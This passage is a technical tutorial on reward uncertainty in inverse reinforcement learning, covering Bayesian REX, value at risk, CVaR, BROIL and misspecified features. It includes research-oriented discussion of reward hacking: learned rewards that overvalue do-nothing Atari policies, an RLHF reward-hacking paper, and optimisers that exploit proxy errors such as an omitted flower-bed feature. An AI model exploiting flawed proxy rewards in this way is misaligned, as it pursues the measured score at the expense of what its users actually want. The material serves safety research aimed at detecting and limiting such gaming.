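The posterior bound held in 98% of trials. The older bound always held, but it would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. Its values in the table are uninformative because no policy on these grids can lose more than 10. Each cell has one type of terrain and the weights have a 1-norm of 1, so rewards differ by at most 1, and γ = 0.9 limits the discounted sum of those differences to 10.

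The worst-case feature-count bound was much tighter than Syed and Schapire's, but it did badly in a driving test. The reward had six features, five for the car's lane and one for collisions. The demonstration was a single 100-step drive that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. The researchers ranked three policies by each bound and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Posterior bound |
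|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last because that driver spent far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and the bound allowed for a reward that depends only on lanes. Collisions take up fewer steps than driving in a lane, so even the driver who aimed for other cars had a smaller maximum difference from the demonstrator in expected feature counts. The posterior bound ranked all three drivers correctly because the demonstrator's choices made a lane-only reward unlikely.

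### Bayesian REX

The posterior bound requires solving a planning problem for every sample. In an Atari game, one sample would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, according to Brown, Coleman and colleagues. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), uses ranked demonstrations and the Bradley-Terry model instead, so inferring the weights involves no planning:

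1. Train a neural network to convert four successive frames of the game into 64 features.
2. Freeze the network, so that the reward is w · φ(s) with 64 unknown weights.
3. Add up the features over each demonstration and store the sums.
4. Sample weight vectors, using the stored sums to calculate how well each one explains the rankings.

The network in step 1 learns several tasks at once. It predicts which demonstrations rank higher, which action connects two successive states, what will happen next, and how far apart in time two states are. It also reconstructs the frames. The tasks other than ranking encourage the network to keep information that it might not need for ranking alone.

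The stored sums make step 4 fast. With 12 demonstrations, each proposed w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, regardless of the length of the demonstrations or the size of the network. Drawing 100,000 samples using 66 pairwise rankings took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor.

To evaluate a policy, the researchers averaged its feature sums over 100 runs, multiplied the average by W and took the 5% quantile of the resulting returns. They kept the Euclidean length of w at 1. They did not discount, so each step of a run counted equally.

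Rankings contain less information than optimal demonstrations when there are very few runs to learn from. On small grids, two ranked random runs led to an average policy loss of 1.779, compared with 0.044 for Bayesian IRL with two optimal demonstrations. With ten of each, the losses were 0.019 and 0.020, respectively. On each of five Atari games, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored higher than the best demonstration.

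### Policies that do nothing

Brown, Coleman and colleagues then tested whether the posterior could judge policies that it had not produced. Policies A to D came from successive stages of training on the real game score, so each was better than the one before. A further policy never did anything. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the results were:

| Policy | Predicted mean | 0.05-VaR | Real score | Steps |
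|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The mean and the VaR both ranked policies A to D correctly. But the do-nothing policy had the highest mean, and only the VaR revealed a problem. Its mean is high because its runs last until the emulator stops them. It earns 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for policy D. Long runs also magnify the effect of uncertainty about the weights. If every step has the same features, a run ten times as long has ten times the mean return and ten times the standard deviation.

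The VaR was less reliable in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The do-nothing policy never releases the ball. The table also includes a strong policy that the researchers trained on the most probable reward function in the posterior.

| Policy | Real score | Mean, before | 0.05-VaR, before | Mean, after | 0.05-VaR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
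| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Strong policy | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the researchers added more rankings, the do-nothing policy had a higher VaR than policy A, which played weakly but scored points. The strong policy had by far the lowest VaR. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so no demonstration showed a player reaching the top rows of bricks. The rankings were therefore consistent with a reward function that penalises hitting those bricks.

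The researchers then ranked one run of the strong policy above all the demonstrations and one run of the do-nothing policy below them. With these two rankings added, both measures ordered all six policies correctly. This is evidence that a few well-chosen rankings can correct a posterior, but not that the new posterior would evaluate other unusual policies correctly, since the added rankings concerned the policies that the original posterior had evaluated incorrectly.

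The failure was clearer in Seaquest, a submarine game. The do-nothing policy had a VaR of 842.5, while none of the four players exceeded 25.4. Including one ranked do-nothing run lowered the policy's VaR to −578.2. Run length again explains the initial error. The do-nothing policy's VaR per step was 0.008, below the players' 0.010 to 0.011, but it played more than 40 times as many steps.

Recordings of human players in Space Invaders also show the effect of length. Someone who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing had a VaR of 39.0, higher than the 25.9 of someone who shot at two columns of aliens and scored 315. Over the first 600 steps of each recording, the VaRs were 13.8 and 15.0, which ranks the higher-scoring player first. Cutting every run to the same length is a useful check, but it should not replace the full comparison, because surviving longer can be an achievement.

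The choice of features also affects whether the VaR reveals the problem. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) describes an earlier version of the method that used features trained only on the rankings. In that version, the do-nothing policy in Breakout had a mean of 6,256.2 and a VaR of −134.9, well below policy A's −1.7, so the VaR did reveal the problem. Those runs lasted 99,994 steps instead of 7,000, but scaling the VaR in proportion would still leave it at about −9.

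Other ways of estimating uncertainty had different weaknesses. An ensemble of five separately trained reward networks gave the do-nothing policy the lowest VaR in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, but also gave policy D a lower VaR than policy A in all three. Randomly switching off parts of the network's last layer gave the do-nothing policy the highest VaR in Breakout and Seaquest.

Using the same posterior for training and evaluation is also risky. In 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained on the Bayesian REX reward scored 649, while one trained on the game's real score reached 2,135. Yet under the posterior, the first policy had the higher VaR, 38.1 compared with 19.5. It had learned behaviour that the posterior overvalues, and evaluating it with the same weights could not reveal the error.

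### Normal posteriors without sampling

Much recent work on reward uncertainty concerns language models, whose reward models often end in a linear layer. Researchers can then replace sampling with a Laplace approximation, which is a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. Its covariance depends on how sharply the fit worsens around those weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds this approximation to a trained reward model with about 512 final-layer weights and uses the uncertainty to decide which comparisons to ask people for.

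If the weights are normal with mean m and covariance Σ, the expected return of a policy is also normal:

ρ ~ N(m · μ, μᵀΣμ)

The 0.05-VaR is then m · μ − 1.645√(μᵀΣμ), which can be computed without samples. Suppose the grass weight has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, close to the values for the three samples above. The short route's return has mean 0.97 and standard deviation 0.45, so its VaR is 0.23. There is a 45% probability that the grass weight is below −0.56, which would make the long route better. But this distribution also gives a 16% probability that the owner likes the robot to cross grass, so a distribution chosen for its convenient formula can assign probability to preferences that nobody has.

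*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for a response's advantage, which is its reward relative to its group's average. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, so the probability that the sign is wrong is more useful than a general measure of uncertainty. When comparing policies A and B, the equivalent is the probability that w · (μ_A − μ_B) has the opposite sign to its mean.

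### Penalising uncertain returns

A quantile is only one way to account for uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several common rules for scoring language-model responses from one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The expectation is over the uncertain reward r, and β controls how heavily the score penalizes risk. The score approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β approaches 0. If r is normal with variance σ², the score equals the mean minus σ²/(2β).

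The same formula applies to the returns in Wμ. For the short route under the three sampled grass weights, the exact score at β = 0.5 is 0.76, and the normal formula gives 0.77. At β = 0.1, the exact score is 0.45, but the normal formula gives −0.03, even though the worst of the three returns is 0.34. Hahami and colleagues warn about this error, which occurs because the variance penalty keeps growing as β falls, even when the resulting score is lower than every sampled return.

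The paper is theoretical and treats the quality of the posterior as a separate problem. With an ensemble of five reward models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. For heavy-tailed distributions, the paper suggests quantile-based measures instead of the exponential average, which a few extreme samples can dominate.

### Checking the posterior itself

A 5% quantile is meaningful only if about 5% of true returns fall below it. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests the reliability of uncertainty estimates for language-model rewards, including those from ensembles and Bayesian final layers. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for two responses do not overlap, and penalises confident errors. Model size and starting point affected the results most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and the results suggest that many would have done better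 with models already tuned to predict rewards.

The overlap test treats each response separately, so it can miss a clear preference when both rewards depend on the same uncertain weights, as in the delivery example with overlapping ranges. *RewardUQ* also evaluates individual responses rather than policies that make many decisions, so its tests don't cover errors that accumulate over a long run.

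Bajgar and colleagues used 8 by 8 grids to check how often 90% posterior intervals contained the true reward in sequential decision problems. Their method's intervals contained it in 90% of states, but those of AVRIL, an earlier fast method, did so in only 52%. A value at risk calculated from AVRIL's posterior would therefore have made a policy look much safer than it was. The grids match the method's assumptions about the expert and the rewards, so the result shows that the approximation works but doesn't test whether people behave as the method assumes.

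Their method also makes policy loss easier to calculate in large problems, because it represents uncertainty about the optimal return, which the dot product doesn't provide, without solving a planning problem for each sample. In the Lunar Lander simulation, the researchers used it to choose starting states for new demonstrations, partly by the value at risk of the policy's loss. The learner improved substantially faster than with randomly chosen states. The method also learned two Atari games directly from pixels, but the researchers did not test whether its intervals were calibrated for those games.

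### Which uncertainty to reduce

Not all reward uncertainty affects which policy to choose. Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study a learner that has many recorded transitions but can afford to learn the reward of only a few. It fits a linear reward to the labelled ones and trains a cautious policy on all the data. They prove that, with high probability, the policy's loss is at most

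Γ + (2α/(1 − γ)) √E[σ(s, a)²]

Γ depends only on the recorded transitions, σ(s, a) is the uncertainty in the reward of a state-action pair, and α here is a confidence factor. The expectation is over the pairs that the truly optimal policy visits, so uncertainty about pairs it never visits does not affect the bound.

The bound is conservative because it combines uncertainties state by state and does not account for how errors cancel along a run. If the delivery robot's three weights are independent with variance 1, the standard deviation of the short route's return is 1.57. The corresponding expression in the bound, √E[σ²]/(1 − γ), is 5.2.

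The algorithm, called SURE, estimates where the optimal policy would go, since that policy is unknown until the reward is learned. After each new label, it trains a policy, finds the transitions that currently look most valuable and uses successor features to identify states from which the agent can reach them. It then requests a reward label for a transition that is both uncertain and likely to lead to those valuable states. In the experiments, SURE performed nearly as well as a learner with every reward label while using only a few. Errors in early estimates can lead to poor queries, since a valuable region may look worthless until someone labels it.

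## Choosing a policy when the weights are uncertain

A robot often has to act before anyone knows for sure what its owner wants. The sampled weights used to evaluate a given policy can also help find a good one, but this requires a rule for combining a policy's returns under all the samples into one number. That number can be the average return, the lowest return, or a blend of the average and the returns under the worst few samples.

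These rules can select different routes even when there are only two to choose from. If the grass weight is equally likely to be −0.1, −0.2 or −1.2, the short route has the higher average return (0.97 against 0.916), but the long route has the higher minimum return (0.916 against 0.34).

### Planning for the average weights

The first rule is the easiest to apply, because a policy's average return over N samples equals its return under the mean weights w̄:

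(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ · μ(π) = [(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ] · μ(π) = w̄ · μ(π)

The policy with the highest average return is therefore the best policy for w̄, and finding it requires solving only one planning problem, however many samples there are. In the example, w̄ = (−0.5, −0.2, 2), and its grass weight is above the threshold of −0.56, so the short route is best. If rewards are nonlinear in the features, one can instead average the sampled reward functions pair by pair, because the return is always linear in the rewards.

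The same policy also minimises the average policy loss, since the best attainable return under each sample does not depend on the chosen policy. The short route's average loss is 0.576/3 = 0.192. Learning the true weights before setting off would therefore raise the average return by 0.192.

However, w̄ does not show how much the samples disagree. If three samples all had a grass weight of −0.5, the choice would be the same, but the short route would carry no risk.

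### Planning for the worst weights

The second rule picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. It ignores how likely each sample is, so it would pick the long route even if the grass weight of −1.2 had a probability of one in a thousand.

The result depends heavily on which weights count as possible. If every w with a 1-norm of at most 1 is possible, a policy's lowest return is −‖μ‖∞, the negative of its largest absolute feature count, so the best policy is to stay at home, where all the counts are zero. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could be lava.

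The policy with the best worst-case expected return is sometimes random. Suppose the weights are either (−1.2, −0.2, 2), for an owner who minds grass, or (−0.1, −0.6, 2), for one who minds pavement. The short route returns 0.34 under the first weights and 0.93 under the second, while the long route returns 0.916 and −0.168. A robot that takes the short route 65% of the time, and the long route otherwise, has an expected return of about 0.54 under either set of weights, which is higher than the worst case for either route alone. This guarantee applies only to the average over many deliveries.

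### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the minimum. The α-CVaR of a policy's return is the average return over the fraction α of the plausible weights that give the policy its lowest returns. With α = 1 it is the average over all the weights, and with N equally likely samples and α = 1/N it is the minimum. Brown and colleagues label the same quantity by 1 − α, so their 0.95 refers to the worst 5%.

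For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of all returns at or below the value at risk. With a finite number of samples, the cutoff may fall partway through a sample's probability, so only part of that sample's weight counts. For example, the worst half of three equally likely samples contains all of the worst sample and half of the next. The short route's 0.5-CVaR is therefore (2/3) × 0.34 + (1/3) × 1.24 = 0.64.

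If the worst grass weight were −12 instead of −1.2, the short route's 0.5-VaR would still be 1.24, but its 0.5-CVaR would fall from 0.64 to −5.84.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, developed a formula that avoids having to find the tail first. They worked with financial losses. For a return Z, the formula becomes

CVaR_α(Z) = max over σ of { σ − (1/α) E[(σ − Z)₊] }

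where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number σ is a threshold, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by α. Raising σ slightly adds that amount to the first term but increases the penalty by P(Z < σ)/α times as much. It therefore pays to raise σ until the probability of falling below it reaches α, which happens at the value at risk. There, the penalty equals the average shortfall within the tail, and subtracting it leaves the tail's average.

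For the short route with α = 0.5, setting σ to the sampled returns 0.34, 1.24 and 1.33 gives 0.34, 0.64 and 0.61. The largest is 0.64, as before. Trying these three values of σ is enough because the expression is piecewise linear in σ and changes slope only at a sampled return.

The formula also makes it easier to search for a policy, because one can choose the policy and σ together. If returns are linear in the decision, the expression is jointly concave, so every local maximum is a global one. Value at risk, by contrast, can have many local optima. The 1999 paper assumed continuous distributions, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended the theory to samples and other discrete distributions.

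For a normal posterior with mean m and covariance Σ, the 0.05-CVaR is m · μ − 2.06√(μᵀΣμ). The value at risk has the same form, with 1.645 in place of 2.06. If the grass weight has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the short route's 0.05-CVaR is 0.04. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems. Each action has a linear reward with a normal posterior, and the best action is the one with the highest CVaR under the current posterior. The penalty for uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and the posterior narrows.

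### BROIL's linear program

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), the method of Brown and colleagues, maximises

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return)

where λ is between 0 and 1. The designer chooses λ to set how much the average matters relative to the tail, and α to set how far into the tail to look. With λ = 1, BROIL plans for the mean weights.

The main idea is to search over occupancies u instead of policies. Each sample i has a fixed weight vector wᵢ, an unknown return ρᵢ and an unknown shortfall zᵢ. The problem is to maximise

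λ (1/N) Σᵢ ρᵢ + (1 − λ) [σ − (1/(αN)) Σᵢ zᵢ]

over u, σ and z, subject to

- ρᵢ = uᵀΦwᵢ for every sample;
- zᵢ ≥ σ − ρᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample;
- the flow equation for every state, and u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The weights are known within each sample, so uᵀΦwᵢ is linear in the occupancies u. The positive part (σ − ρᵢ)₊ is not linear, but a variable zᵢ can replace it, with the inequalities zᵢ ≥ σ − ρᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0. When λ is below 1, a larger zᵢ lowers the objective, so the solver makes each zᵢ as small as the inequalities allow, which is (σ − ρᵢ)₊. The whole problem is then linear, and the occupancies that solve it determine the policy.

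Since each wᵢ determines the rewards of all states together, the program preserves the correlations between those rewards and doesn't need the rectangular sets used in robust planning. It also solves one problem for all the samples, whereas minimising CVaR of policy loss would first require computing the best return under each sample. Brown and colleagues solved a 60 by 60 grid (3,600 states) in two minutes on average with a standard solver on a laptop, excluding the time needed to sample the posterior.

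For the delivery robot, the only free choice is the probability q of taking the short route. Relative to the long route, the short route gains 0.414 and 0.324 under the first two samples and loses 0.576 under the third. With CVaR over the worst third, the objective is

0.916 + q [0.054λ − 0.576(1 − λ)]

The bracket is positive only if λ is above 0.576/0.63, or about 0.91. The robot always takes the short route above that value and the long route below it. The threshold is high because the loss in the tail is more than ten times the average gain. If CVaR covers the worst two thirds instead, the loss in the tail is 0.126 and the threshold falls to 0.7, so the meaning of λ depends on α. A designer can solve the program for several values of λ and compare the resulting means and CVaRs.

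### Returns relative to the expert

BROIL can also maximise the mean and CVaR of the policy's advantage over the expert:

ρ(π, wᵢ) − ρ(π_E, wᵢ) = wᵢ · [μ(π) − μ̂_E]

Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret. It uses the expert's estimated feature counts μ̂_E, so computing it doesn't require knowing the expert's policy or solving a planning problem for each sample. The only change to the linear program is replacing σ − ρᵢ with σ − ρᵢ + wᵢ · μ̂_E.

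Subtracting the expert's return does not affect the mean-return policy, because the subtracted average is the same for every policy. But it can change which samples are in the tail. Of the two owners above, one minds grass and the other minds pavement. If both are still equally likely after a demonstration of the long route, maximising the lowest return leads to the 65% mixture. But relative to the expert, the short route loses 0.576 with the first owner and gains 1.098 with the second. The long route loses nothing with either owner, so maximising the lowest advantage leads the robot to copy the expert.

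Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, explain this effect feature by feature. If the policy and the expert have the same count for a feature, uncertainty about its weight cancels out. The risk comes from features whose counts differ, such as terrain that the expert never entered. The policy can still improve on the expert where the posterior has little uncertainty. For example, if pavement has a negative weight in every sample, a policy that takes fewer paved steps than the expert, with the other counts unchanged, has a higher return under every sample.

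Demonstrations cannot determine a constant that raises the return of every delivery route equally. This constant doesn't affect the choice of route, but if it varies between weight samples, it can determine which of them have the lowest returns. Subtracting the expert's return cancels the constant whenever both the policy and the expert deliver. However, errors in μ̂_E, the estimate of the expert's feature counts, affect each sample differently, so a poor estimate can put the wrong samples in the tail.

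### Ageing machines and red cells

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems. In the first, a factory decides whether to replace parts in machines that age through four stages. Replacement has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so the researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and used CVaR over the worst 1%.

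With λ = 1, the best policy never replaced parts. As λ fell, it sometimes replaced them, and with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. A small reduction in mean return led to a large improvement in CVaR. But the worst 1% contains only 20 of the 2,000 samples, so the exact probabilities may depend noticeably on which samples were drawn.

The second problem was a grid with white and red cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The only demonstration stayed on white cells, which suggests that red is worse but not how much worse. It also never entered the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. The researchers drew 2,000 weight vectors with Bayesian IRL and used CVaR over the worst 5%.

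| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| BROIL, λ = 1 | Takes a shortcut through red cells |
| BROIL, λ = 0, own return | Takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
| BROIL, λ = 0, relative to the expert | Avoids red completely |
| Maximum entropy | Moves randomly, sometimes through red and sometimes away from the exit |
| Worst-case method | Avoids red, but moves randomly and may take long to leave |

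The two cautious versions of BROIL differ because white cells may also have negative rewards. A long detour over white can therefore be risky too, and the version that maximises the policy's own return in the tail balances that risk against the risk of entering red. The other version measures the policy against an expert who walked only on white, which makes entering red look riskier.

The worst-case method was a version of Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear programming apprenticeship learning, which assumes that the sign of every weight is known. Brown and colleagues removed this assumption, so their version minimises the largest difference between the policy's feature counts and the expert's. If weights can have either sign, any difference could lower the reward, so the safest policy matches the expert's counts exactly, even if it has to wander around to do so.

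BROIL had both a higher mean return and a higher CVaR than the two other methods. But the researchers calculated these returns over the same posterior that they had used to optimise BROIL's policy, and neither of the other methods was designed to do well on it. The experiment shows that the methods optimise different objectives and that BROIL achieves its own, but it does not test whether the posterior describes a real expert.

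### Policy gradients

The linear program needs known transition probabilities and a list of states. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements in 2021 with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy gradually from its own runs. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its return ρᵢ under every sampled reward.
2. Find the best σ by trying each of these returns.
3. For each action taken, calculate its advantage Aᵢ under every sample, which is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.
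4. Make actions more likely if their weighted advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

With equally likely samples, the weighted advantage is

(1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ [λ + ((1 − λ)/α) 1(ρᵢ ≤ σ)]

Every sample contributes through λ, and those in the current tail receive extra weight. With λ = 1, this is an ordinary policy gradient for the mean reward. The method scores the same runs under all the rewards, so it needs more computation than an ordinary policy gradient but no additional runs.

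In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing grey terrain. Crossing was slightly favourable on average but had a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The robot cut straight through the terrain when λ was high and avoided it almost entirely when λ was low. However, the policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. An exact solution for λ = 0 would have the highest possible CVaR, so the optimisation had failed to find it. Javed and colleagues attribute this failure to the abrupt way samples enter and leave the tail.

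Other tests used Bayesian REX to infer linear rewards from a few ranked demonstrations. The comparison with a policy trained on the mean weights is the most informative because both policies use the same posterior.

| Task and measure | Mean weights | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| Rubbish collection: pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Rubbish collection: steps in the forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
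| Robot arm: steps in the unknown area | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The rubbish robot's reward had three features: rubbish, white floor and the grey forbidden area. The three rankings left the value of white floor unclear, and the mean weights for white floor and rubbish were about equal. Under the mean weights, a robot could earn plenty of reward by staying on white floor. Many samples had a negative weight for white floor, so PG-BROIL's policy had to collect rubbish to do well under those too.

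For the robot arm, no demonstration entered the unknown area, and the sampled weights for that area ranged from −1 to 1. Their mean happened to be positive, so the policy for the mean weights entered it. PG-BROIL largely avoided the area without spending less time at the target, although the results varied widely between runs and came from only three repetitions of training.

For rubbish collection, the researchers reported results for the best value of λ they tried, 0.8. They did the same for the Atari game Boxing, where λ = 0.3 gave a score of 23.9 and no other method exceeded 1.7. A designer who doesn't know the reward can't use the true score to choose λ, so these results show what the method can achieve with a well-chosen λ rather than what a designer should expect.

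### When the tail of the posterior is inaccurate

A policy that maximises CVaR depends on the least likely part of the posterior, which is also the hardest to estimate. Bajgar and colleagues measured the consequences on their 100 grids of 8 by 8 cells. They planned with posteriors from ValueWalk, a slow but accurate sampling method; QVIRL, their faster Q-based variational method; and AVRIL. They then scored every policy under the ValueWalk posterior, on the scale where a random policy earns 0 and the best policy 100 under the true reward. CVaR here covers the worst tenth.

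| Posterior and aim | True return | Mean return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the accurate posterior, planning for CVaR raised CVaR by 2.2 and lowered the mean by 4.4. With QVIRL's posterior, it raised CVaR by only 0.7, much less than the standard errors of about 3 and 4, and lowered the mean by 16.8. Bajgar and colleagues take the remaining gap to ValueWalk as a sign that QVIRL approximates the tail less well than the mean. With QVIRL on these grids, planning for the mean would have been better, since it was almost as safe and had a much higher mean. AVRIL's cautious policy was better than its policy for the mean on all three measures, but still far worse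 than either policy from the other posteriors.

Caution makes a clearer difference when the uncertainty is concentrated in one tile. In a smaller grid, Bajgar and colleagues told the learner all the rewards except that of one tile, which lay on the shortest path from a corner to the goal. The single demonstration was consistent with either crossing the tile or going round it. Under the mean reward, crossing was worth 8.0 and going round 5.2. When the researchers maximised the mean minus two standard deviations, crossing was worth 2.7, and the learner went round. Subtracting this penalty from each tile separately would be too pessimistic if many tiles were unknown, because it would assume that all of them turn out badly at once.

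## When the features are wrong or incomplete

Value at risk, BROIL and the other methods for uncertain weights assume that some w gives the true reward. If no w does, the estimated returns can be wrong no matter how well one knows the weights.

### The part of the reward that the features miss

Write the true reward as r = Φw + ε, where ε contains one error for each state-action pair. The true return of a policy with occupancy u and feature counts μ = Φᵀu is then

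ρ = uᵀr = uᵀΦw + uᵀε = μᵀw + uᵀε

The dot product μᵀw is therefore wrong by uᵀε. Since occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ), the size of this error is at most the largest |ε| divided by 1 − γ.

Suppose P2 is a flower bed, worth 1 less than pavement, but the designer coded it as pavement. With weights (−1, −0.2, 2), ε is −1 in P2 and 0 everywhere else. The long route has an occupancy of 0.81 in P2, so its true return is 0.106 rather than 0.916. The short route still returns 0.52 and is now better. The general bound on the error is 10, because it covers a robot that stays in the flower bed forever.

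Measuring uncertainty about the weights doesn't reveal this mistake. If the posterior has narrowed to the weights above, every sample gives the long route a return of 0.916, so the mean, value at risk and CVaR of its return are all 0.916.

Changing the weights can only shift the error from one route to another. A pavement weight of −0.499 gives the long route its correct return of 0.106 but lowers the short route's estimate from 0.52 to 0.22.

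The missing feature also distorts the weights learned from demonstrations. An owner who knows about the flowers takes the short route. If the pavement and delivery weights are fixed at −0.2 and 2, the model fits this choice only if the grass weight is above −0.56, but the true weight is −1. If the owner later paves over the flower bed, the robot will still cross the grass and earn 0.52 instead of 0.916.

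### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest modelled return and π* the policy with the highest true return. The loss from choosing π̂ is

w · (μ* − μ̂) + (u* − û)ᵀε ≤ (u* − û)ᵀε

because the first term cannot be positive. The loss is therefore at most twice the bound on the evaluation error, and it is zero unless the features overvalue π̂ relative to π*.

A planner tends to find such policies. The modelled return equals the true return minus uᵀε, so among policies with the same true return, the planner picks the one with the lowest uᵀε, the one the features overvalue most. For example, suppose the robot has ten detours to choose from. Nine of them return 0.9, and the features describe them correctly. The tenth crosses the flower bed, with a modelled return of 0.916 and a true return of 0.106. A robot that chooses at random gets a true return of 0.82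 on average, but one that maximises the modelled return always crosses the flower bed and gets 0.106.

The fitted reward may also be less accurate in the states that the optimised policy visits. Fitting the weights keeps the reward errors small mainly in states that appear in the demonstrations or comparisons, and the best policy for the fitted reward may spend most of its time in other states.

### Omitted features

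If the designer leaves out a single feature, the evaluation error is that feature's weight times its expected count, which is −1 × 0.81 in the example. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to omitted features under strong optimisation. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot optimises a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

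They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that optimises a proxy containing only two attributes ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. In the simulation, utility rose at first but eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

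A second theorem gives the conditions under which every incomplete proxy eventually leads to arbitrarily large losses. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns in every attribute can satisfy the first condition. In a discounted problem with bounded rewards, such as the delivery robot's, the loss is bounded. An omitted feature may also be harmless if it doesn't compete with the others. For example, if both delivery routes shake the parcel equally, leaving out shaking does not affect the choice.

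Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant. It can then safely improve the rest, but attributes that nobody has listed are hard to preserve. In the second, the person regularly updates the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough and doesn't waste resources.

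For feature counts, the equivalent of limiting change is to keep the policy's occupancies close to the expert's. The errors in the two policies' returns then differ by at most

max |ε| × ‖u − u_E‖₁

This holds whatever the missing features are. Matching only the expert's feature counts does not guarantee this, because two policies with the same counts can visit different states.

### Teaching risk

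An expert and a learner may also describe the world with different features. A driver notices that a pedestrian looks distracted, for example, while the car has only distance sensors. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, assume that the true reward is w · φ(s), but that the learner sees only Aφ(s) for some matrix A. They define the teaching risk as

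max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1

where the true weights w have length 1. A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in the feature counts that the learner cannot see, so the teaching risk measures how much an invisible change can matter. If the learner simply lacks some of the features, it equals the Euclidean length of the missing weights.

With weights (−1, −0.2, 2), scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is 0.09 for a robot that cannot detect pavement, 0.45 for one that cannot detect grass and 0.89 for one that cannot detect deliveries.

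If the learner exactly matches the expert's counts for the features it can see, the two true returns differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between the complete feature counts. Suppose a second long route has the same visible counts as the first but avoids the flower bed. An owner who demonstrates the second route cannot prevent the robot from choosing the first. The complete counts differ by 0.81, and the teaching risk is 0.41 with flowers as a fourth feature. Multiplying these and undoing the scaling of the weights gives a bound of exactly 0.81, which equals the true loss.

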